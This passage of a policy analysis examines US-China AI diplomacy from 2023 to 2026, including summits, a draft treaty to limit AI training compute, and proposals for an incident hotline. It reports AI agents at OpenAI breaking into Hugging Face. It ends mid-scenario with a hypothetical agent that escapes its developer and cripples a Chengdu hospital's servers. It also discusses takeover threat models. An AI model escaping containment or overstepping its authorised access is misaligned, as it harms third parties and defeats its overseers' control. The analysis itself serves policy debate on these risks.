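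China's presence probably affected what the delegates discussed. Many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were worried about China, but delegates at Bletchley seemed to discuss only non-state attackers. Frank suggests that the hosts, having invited China, could hardly let the meeting become an argument between rivals. Biological weapons were an easier subject because every country present had already joined the treaty that bans them. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in a speech at the American embassy in London whether a faulty algorithm that ends an old man's health cover is not "existential for him". Even the American government seemed not to want talk of extinction to crowd out harms that people already suffer.

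Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met two weeks later in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times described the meeting in May 2026 as the two countries' first high-level discussion of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between Beijing and Washington, and the leaders authorised their officials to start talks.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them. The Chinese officials dismissed the American concern about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and turned the conversation to US controls on exporting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The meeting produced no agreement.

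This account may be one-sided. The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department, and a Chinese delegate might remember the day differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered an explanation consistent with the account: Chinese officials suspect a trap whenever Americans propose to limit a technology.

Biden and Xi did agree at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that November that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan later called this "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

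The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of their command and control. A government could comply and still have software watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response, as long as a person gives the order. If the software were wrong and that person had six minutes to decide, they might have little control in practice. Still, the understanding is more specific than most later statements on human control, because it identifies a particular decision that a person must make.

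### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. He found its officials far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested, and the talks lapsed for more than a year.

Interest revived in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health services. The Los Angeles Times reported that the model alarmed officials in both Beijing and Washington, and that they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to China in May. A senior American official said the White House had not yet decided how formal the channel should be.

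The Trump administration therefore returned to the subject mostly out of fear of misuse, though the same officials also worried that Mythos was unpredictable. But Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, said in the week of the visit that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

In Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials soon argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, a reason that had little to do with safety. They made this argument to a Hong Kong newspaper, where Chinese officials could also read it, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

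There was no public progress on talks for the next four months, even after the Hugging Face incident in July and a prominent speech that month in which Xi named loss of control as a risk. In the week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. But the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China, and that senior officials doubted anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Trump was calling the growing concern about AI a "hoax". Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, thought it "entirely unlikely" that the two governments would hold even one dialogue meeting before the summit.

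### The September dialogue and the Washington summit

Chinese and American trade negotiators met in the United States on the weekend of 19 September 2026 and added AI to their eighth round of economic consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September. Three days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

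The spokesman did not say what the negotiators had discussed about AI. On the American side, Bessent focused on the incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The trade talks were convenient for the two governments because the officials already knew each other and had a meeting scheduled. But AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and farm purchases, and a dispute over those could delay it.

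Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September and called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Late the following night, the White House announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit had brought no major breakthrough.

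The two governments described these results in nearly the same terms, differing mainly on the name. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that China had accepted the term. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called it the China–US AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next meeting "by November", and the ministry expected it in November.

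The phrase "risks and benefits" covers loss of control, but also hacking, biological weapons and lost jobs. The announcement of the channel is vague too. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments had agreed to warn each other but had not settled the question of definition that would have divided them over the Hugging Face break-in.

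### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again. He expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would also compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology and try to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Sharing test methods would be directly relevant to loss of control, but it would not require anyone to withhold a model that failed the tests.

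On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi, Trump and Bessent have each given a different account of what the leaders agreed about AI.

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not report Trump agreeing to this, and it mentions neither military AI nor the new dialogue.

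Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi both thought some guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He had in mind at least minimal protection. Asked what that would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech news report. He later spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they would not destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) collects these remarks and another from the same days, "whoever wins SI wins".

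Bessent's version is the most specific. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included it. Just after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

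Bessent may well be right about what the two men said to each other, since he was at the table and Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with his account. But he described the agreement in three ways in one interview, and they do not mean the same thing. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" would rule out a drone that picks its own target. Banning autonomy for "major military actions" might allow that drone. His last version, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved, would let a general order an invasion and leave every later choice to machines.

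The weakest of these readings fits what the American armed forces are doing. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the US military, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Being "involved" may also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He said China's army wants AI precisely to decide faster than its enemies.

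Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met Trump and Xi that afternoon. Their joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The list does not include the Lima understanding, though the declaration would have been a natural place to extend it to Russia. Putin said afterwards that the three leaders broadly agreed on monitoring some uses of AI to prevent security threats.

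### Whether the November round took place

No news outlet seems to have reported a separate round of the AI dialogue by early December 2026. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. But the presidents had an hour for Taiwan, trade, drugs, Iran and AI, and by Trump's account they did not define what they were agreeing to. Bessent had also led his audience to expect that experts from the two countries would exchange testing methods, but nobody has reported that they did.

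China's Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which also came out of that year's summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI dialogue had met as well, one of the governments would probably have mentioned it. Neither did, so the round was most likely delayed.

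The governments had also agreed to create the incident channel, but nobody had announced that it was working, who would answer at each end, or what would count as an incident. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 large economies.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

In September, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to continue its dialogue with the United States but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

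In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but don't recommend policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can make rules. The panel can report on loss of control, and a shared scientific account might make it harder for a delegation to call the subject academic, as the Chinese side did in 2024.

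The Security Council heard a briefing on AI in September 2026, which created no obligations. The council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but China and the United States can each veto them.

China also proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and has since launched it. Chinese officials have presented it largely as a way to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries, a different purpose from restraining the most advanced systems. The United States is unlikely to accept rules from any of these bodies while Trump is president. At the APEC summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, though he also said that "we have to watch" the technology.

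### Human control over what?

Almost everyone in these talks has endorsed human control of something. The agreements differ in what the human is supposed to control.

| What humans should control | Who has accepted it | In what form | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, 2024 | A public understanding between the two leaders | AI that detects attacks or advises commanders |
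| The launch of major military operations | Trump and Xi in 2026, according to Bessent | Remarks by one side | Possibly weapons that choose their own targets once an operation has begun |
| AI in general | Xi; Bessent in similar words | Separate statements | Almost anything, because nobody has defined it |
| How capable AI systems become | Neither government | None | Whatever each country's own law permits |

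The promises near the top of the table require governments to give up little. No leader wants software to start a nuclear war, so in the Lima understanding Biden and Xi gave up something that neither is likely to have wanted. A general who insists on approving every operation loses some speed but keeps all his weapons. But a limit on development would take away something both governments want. Bessent drew this distinction when he told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and added that the United States must stay ahead. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

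Even so, the two governments' positions have shifted. In Geneva, the Americans raised runaway AI and the Chinese changed the subject. By the autumn of 2026, Xi was at the White House asking for human control of AI, and the American president was reluctant. This is a real change in what Chinese leaders are prepared to say, though a general appeal for human control commits Xi to very little. Remler, who attended the Geneva meeting, thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is behind.

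The nuclear and military promises also address a different problem from the one that worries most AI safety researchers. Both bar commanders from handing certain decisions to a machine. When agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no one had delegated that decision to them, and no armed force was involved. The break-in would still have happened if both governments had fully kept the Lima understanding and Bessent's military agreement.

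## The case for a binding limit on advanced AI

People who want the United States and China to limit how capable AI systems become argue that each government should want a limit for its own sake, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. They don't ask either government to be generous or to trust the other.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

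### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that uncontrolled superintelligence would harm every state. A system with its own aims would have no reason to spare the country that built it. Scher and colleagues think it could kill everyone deliberately, to stop people from building a rival AI, or incidentally, while pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They believe humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, such as engineered viruses and wars that AI sets off. If they are right, the first country to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would gain nothing, whereas the first to build an atomic bomb gained power over the others.

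The next premise is that no state can yet control such a system. Developers cannot directly give a trained model a particular goal. They can't reliably stop today's models from lying to users or from giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests, and these are far easier problems than controlling something smarter than people. Some companies hope that AI systems will do the missing safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that a system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, while one that could solve it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on the companies' plan, though it doesn't show that the plan would fail.

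If one country held back alone, the danger would remain. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind likewise said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said something similar, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

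Bessent accepts this premise but draws the opposite conclusion. "We can't pause," he said in September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, quotes the remark and suggests that, read optimistically, it means Chinese cooperation could change his mind. People who favour a limit agree with him that stopping alone is futile, but they conclude that both countries should stop together.

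If all three premises hold, each state has a selfish interest in mutual restraint. The second premise matters most. A government that thinks nobody can control superintelligence has reason to want both sides to stop, but one that trusts its own laboratories and doubts only its rival's has reason to try to win. Game theorists represent this difference as a change in the payoffs.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a ten per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case for a limit does not depend on certainty. They point out that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is fair as a point about values, but nuclear regulators can analyse existing reactors, while the advanced AI in question has not been built.

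### What the MIRI draft would require

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other countries. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other state by offering members access to AI chips and, if necessary, sanctioning states that refuse to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

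The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test for that ability or confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so the limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The largest limit, 10²⁴, is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The H100 in the table is a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

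| Operations used in training | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site | Two years on 16 H100 chips to reach the upper end |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned | A tenth of the limit for new models |

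These limits would do more than hold AI at its existing level. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using them, partly because many had been published and nobody could recall them, but no one could retrain them heavily. A Chinese inspector could also refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in Texas, and an American inspector could do the same in Shanghai. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

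Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and would normally refuse sales to countries outside the treaty.

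The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make a model more capable without extra computing power. The restrictions cover work on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. If the technical body banned a line of research outright, scientists could not publish or teach it either. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, which they think is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

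A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions against a member or an outsider, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The member taking action would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

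This is the weakest part of the draft as it applies to the two main parties, China and the United States. Because the council acts by consensus, either could apparently block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection on its own territory. The other could then only impose its own sanctions, commit sabotage or attack a nuclear-armed state, and it would have to hope that state kept its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. That may be true for smaller countries, but the examples of force they give are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

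The treaty has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They also accept that governments are not ready to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

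### Pacing, the milder version

Center for American Progress published its proposal shortly before the American and Chinese talks of September 2026. It takes up the call in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to slow development deliberately, on the grounds that safety research lacks time more than it lacks money or chips. The United States should propose five deliverables:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety warnings, which is an incident channel under another name.
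2. A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both sides to take steps to slow down.
3. A working group on pacing, open to officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models.
5. A joint statement by Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on the risk of losing control, committing them to discuss pacing.

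None of these would slow any company down, but they would get the two governments talking about when and how to slow down, which neither had agreed to do. The second is shrewdly worded because its language comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which had asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. Chinese officials could therefore hardly dismiss the phrase as an American trap.

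According to the proposal, mutual trust "is not a prerequisite" for serious talks, because self-interest is enough. The Chinese Communist Party has an interest in protecting its rule from runaway AI, and it probably worries more about an American laboratory releasing a model too early than about its own laboratories. Alarm can evidently change the Trump administration's policy. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration dislikes regulation but had already restricted some American models, keeping two of Anthropic's off the market for weeks.

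Rival states can have self-interested reasons to support some of the five even if they don't trust each other. If American laboratories published their safety methods and China published nothing, Americans could still benefit, because Chinese developers might use those methods to make their own models safer. But the proposal goes too far in saying that such methods bring no lasting competitive advantage. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so a technique that makes a model obedient can also increase its sales.

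Self-interest is a weaker substitute for a binding agreement when the goal is to slow AI development itself. The Center for American Progress writes that "all that is needed" is for both sides to understand how severe the risk is. But Chinese fear of American laboratories gives China a reason to want American restraint without giving it a reason to slow its own companies. The side that slows is also at a disadvantage immediately, and it would want proof that the other had slowed too.

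The September summit produced only two of the five deliverables, the agreed channel and the promise of another meeting. By early December, the governments had not announced a working group on pacing.

### The American bill

A bill in the US Congress would start with a domestic limit. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The House version generally defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training altogether. Individuals who recklessly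 broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The definition of superintelligence matters a great deal in a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AI that is only as good as people. Their announcement of the bill, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A company could plausibly argue that a model fell under the first wording but not the second.

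The sponsors say they are holding companies to their word. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards, but none has taken meaningful steps to do so, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The charge of inaction is too harsh, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents, though both largely restarted it. Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

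The bill fits awkwardly with the claim that unilateral restraint is futile, because it directs the United States to seek international agreements but would start the American pause without waiting for them. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six-month lead, a long pause would soon put Chinese companies ahead. A supporter could answer that a domestic pause would be strong proof that American rules bind American companies, which the CCTV post also demanded before the United States asks anything of China. But the pause would also give up in advance much of what American negotiators could offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. ControlAI, a campaign group that advised Sanders on the bill, wants both a domestic pause and international agreements. Its US director, Connor Leahy, told the Los Angeles Times that the two countries should monitor each other to ensure that neither pursues AI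 that improves itself.

The bill was still in committee in November and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. But Trump opposes such controls, and the Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

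### Would a limit entrench the powerful?

A treaty like the one MIRI proposes would give two governments a veto over everyone else's AI and let them deny advanced chips to any country that refused to join. It would also give every member government new reasons to watch its scientists. Companies that already had powerful models could keep selling them, but newcomers could not train comparable ones.

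Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power far more. If a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a dictatorship in the distant future.

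Their reassurance about surveillance is weak on any timetable. They note that the United States already spies extensively, including on its own people, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. That shows a government can take such measures, but not that it would use the new powers only for their stated purpose. The safeguards they suggest, transparency and narrow legal authority, depend on courts and a press that can challenge the state. China has neither, and it would be one of the two governments in charge.

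### What would people give up?

A long halt could delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but note that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt useful projects, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even from the upper limit. This answers much of the objection, but it does less to preserve benefits that only a more capable general-purpose system could bring, because the treaty is meant to prevent such systems.

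A longer halt also requires a larger sacrifice. Five years without better general-purpose AI would be a modest sacrifice for a large reduction in the chance of extinction. The case for a halt lasting decades is weaker, because Scher and colleagues themselves think the first few years might provide much of the benefit. They respond that governments can end a long halt early if safety research goes well. But the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the treaty, and whichever country was behind in AI might prefer to keep it.

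### Would the limit hold as AI needs less computing?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without asking permission. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

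Proponents respond with a ban on research. This is consistent, since a limit on computing alone would clearly fail, but it is the least convincing of their answers. Progress can come in sudden steps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. A ban could slow such work but not stop it, so the treaty might delay advanced AI for years, but not for the decades proponents want.

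Delay has also made the draft harder to apply. It assumes that governments act before AI systems can do much AI research themselves, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing models could. The Los Angeles Times reported that by September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were beginning to use their best models to train the next ones. The draft mainly limits training and would let companies keep running their existing models. If those models can find better training methods on their own, inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues expected that to be more intrusive than monitoring training, and perhaps impossible.

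## The case for talks without binding limits

Some people who fear losing control of AI don't want the United States and China to agree to limit its development. They want the two governments to warn each other of accidents, compare safety methods and keep talking. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 fit this view, since neither requires any company to slow down.

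### "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything"

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "The case for talks without binding limits", the week before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The institute welcomed the talks but feared that they would gradually lead to binding constraints, which would hold back only the side that honoured them.

It offers two examples from history. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and built ships without regard to the limits, after the other navies had spent years designing theirs to comply. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons, then secretly built one of the largest arsenals in history, which the countries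 that kept their promise did not expect.

The R Street Institute blames both failures on cheating being easy and hard to detect. That explanation suits the biological weapons convention much better than the naval treaty. Tonnage is fairly easy to count, and Japan left openly, so the naval treaty mainly shows that a limit can leave countries unprepared when a rival withdraws. The biological weapons case is closer to AI because AI development, like a weapons laboratory, is easier to hide than a battleship. But the convention had no inspections, so it shows what can happen to a ban when nobody checks compliance. The institute thinks checking would be nearly impossible for AI, since the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what it can do. The MIRI draft treaty would avoid that problem by counting chips and computation instead.

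The institute also objected to Scott Bessent's leading role. It thought a finance ministry should not be setting technical norms for AI safety, and might agree to binding commitments because they look like results. Bessent has not agreed to any so far.

### An exchange instead of a negotiation

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), argues that the dialogue should be "parallel" rather than a negotiation. The word comes from Matt Sheehan. Each country would test its models for weapons knowledge because it thought the tests worthwhile, explain its methods to the other, and carry on even if the other stopped. In a negotiation, the United States might agree to run the tests only if China did the same.

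One example of talks without binding limits is the 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side already wanted this policy, so officials negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Neither side can cheat on a parallel arrangement, because neither has promised anything. This removes the problem that worries R Street, but it also rules out any step that a government would take only if its rival took it too. Most of the people who say they would accept a pause in frontier development, including Demis Hassabis, would accept it only on that condition. The Brookings proposal is therefore much better suited to testing and monitoring, which protect a country even if it acts alone, than to pacing.

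MacCarthy and Schonander would start with a short list of technical problems:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks;
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build;
- unreliable AI, such as a model whose faulty code or mistaken advice could cripple a power grid.

Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare ways to test for and reduce these dangers, including methods for keeping a model inside a safe environment.

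The talks would exclude three disputes. The first is export controls, which even some supporters of tighter controls want to handle separately. The second is Chinese access to the best American models. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. The third is China's preference for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The experts could discuss how to make such models safer, but China would see pressure to stop publishing them as an attempt to hold back its industry.

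Who attends also matters. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent mainly technical experts and the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials. Diplomats who cannot discuss how to test a model will naturally talk about export controls instead. The talks may have failed because of this mismatch, Chinese suspicion of a trap, or both.

Some other proposals for the dialogue go further. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants it to produce some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American development. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, wants the governments to define red lines for uses such as cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for now. They allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have built some trust. But they also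 say the parties should not aim even at shared norms, which seems inconsistent with allowing for red lines later, since a red line that both sides accept would be a shared norm.

### Visibility without trust

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke set a similar goal in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times in September 2026. She calls trust unrealistic and proposes mutual visibility, where each government can see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. Otherwise, she argues, each will assume the other has abandoned safety and use that as an excuse to race. Unofficial meetings of experts could provide some of this visibility. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such meetings since 2023.

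Visibility helps only if what people see is reassuring, and the Chinese record she cites is mixed. According to the research group Concordia AI, the number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year. An American official could use this record to argue for or against cooperation.

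Thorbecke also wants to keep the talks apart from trade, so that neither side can exchange promises about AI safety for lower tariffs or more chips. The governments instead added AI to their trade talks. They had planned formal AI talks after the May summit but disagreed over scope and timing, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean news report that relays the South China Morning Post. By October, working-level officials were aiming only for a basic framework for AI crises before the Shenzhen summit and leaving the details for later.

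### How an incident channel would work

An accident involving AI could start a conflict if another country mistook it for an attack. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai describes how this could happen. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A message that the activity was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation might give the two countries enough time to prevent this.

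Triolo described to VOA most of what such a channel would need, and Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, examines a model for the line itself. Together they suggest five steps:

1. Each country makes its major AI companies report serious incidents to the government.
2. The governments agree on a threshold above which one must notify the other.
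3. Each side employs technical staff who can judge a report, either in an existing AI safety institute or in a new regulator.
4. The staff send the notice over a secure line that someone watches day and night. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still exchange short messages in a fixed format.
5. The governments settle in advance what a notice can leave out, so that neither has to choose between warning its rival and protecting a secret.

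Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that is meant to stay on the company's computers. The agent escapes, finds a flaw in the software of a hospital in Chengdu and starts storing files on the hospital's servers. Two days later the servers fill up, and doctors can no longer open patient records.

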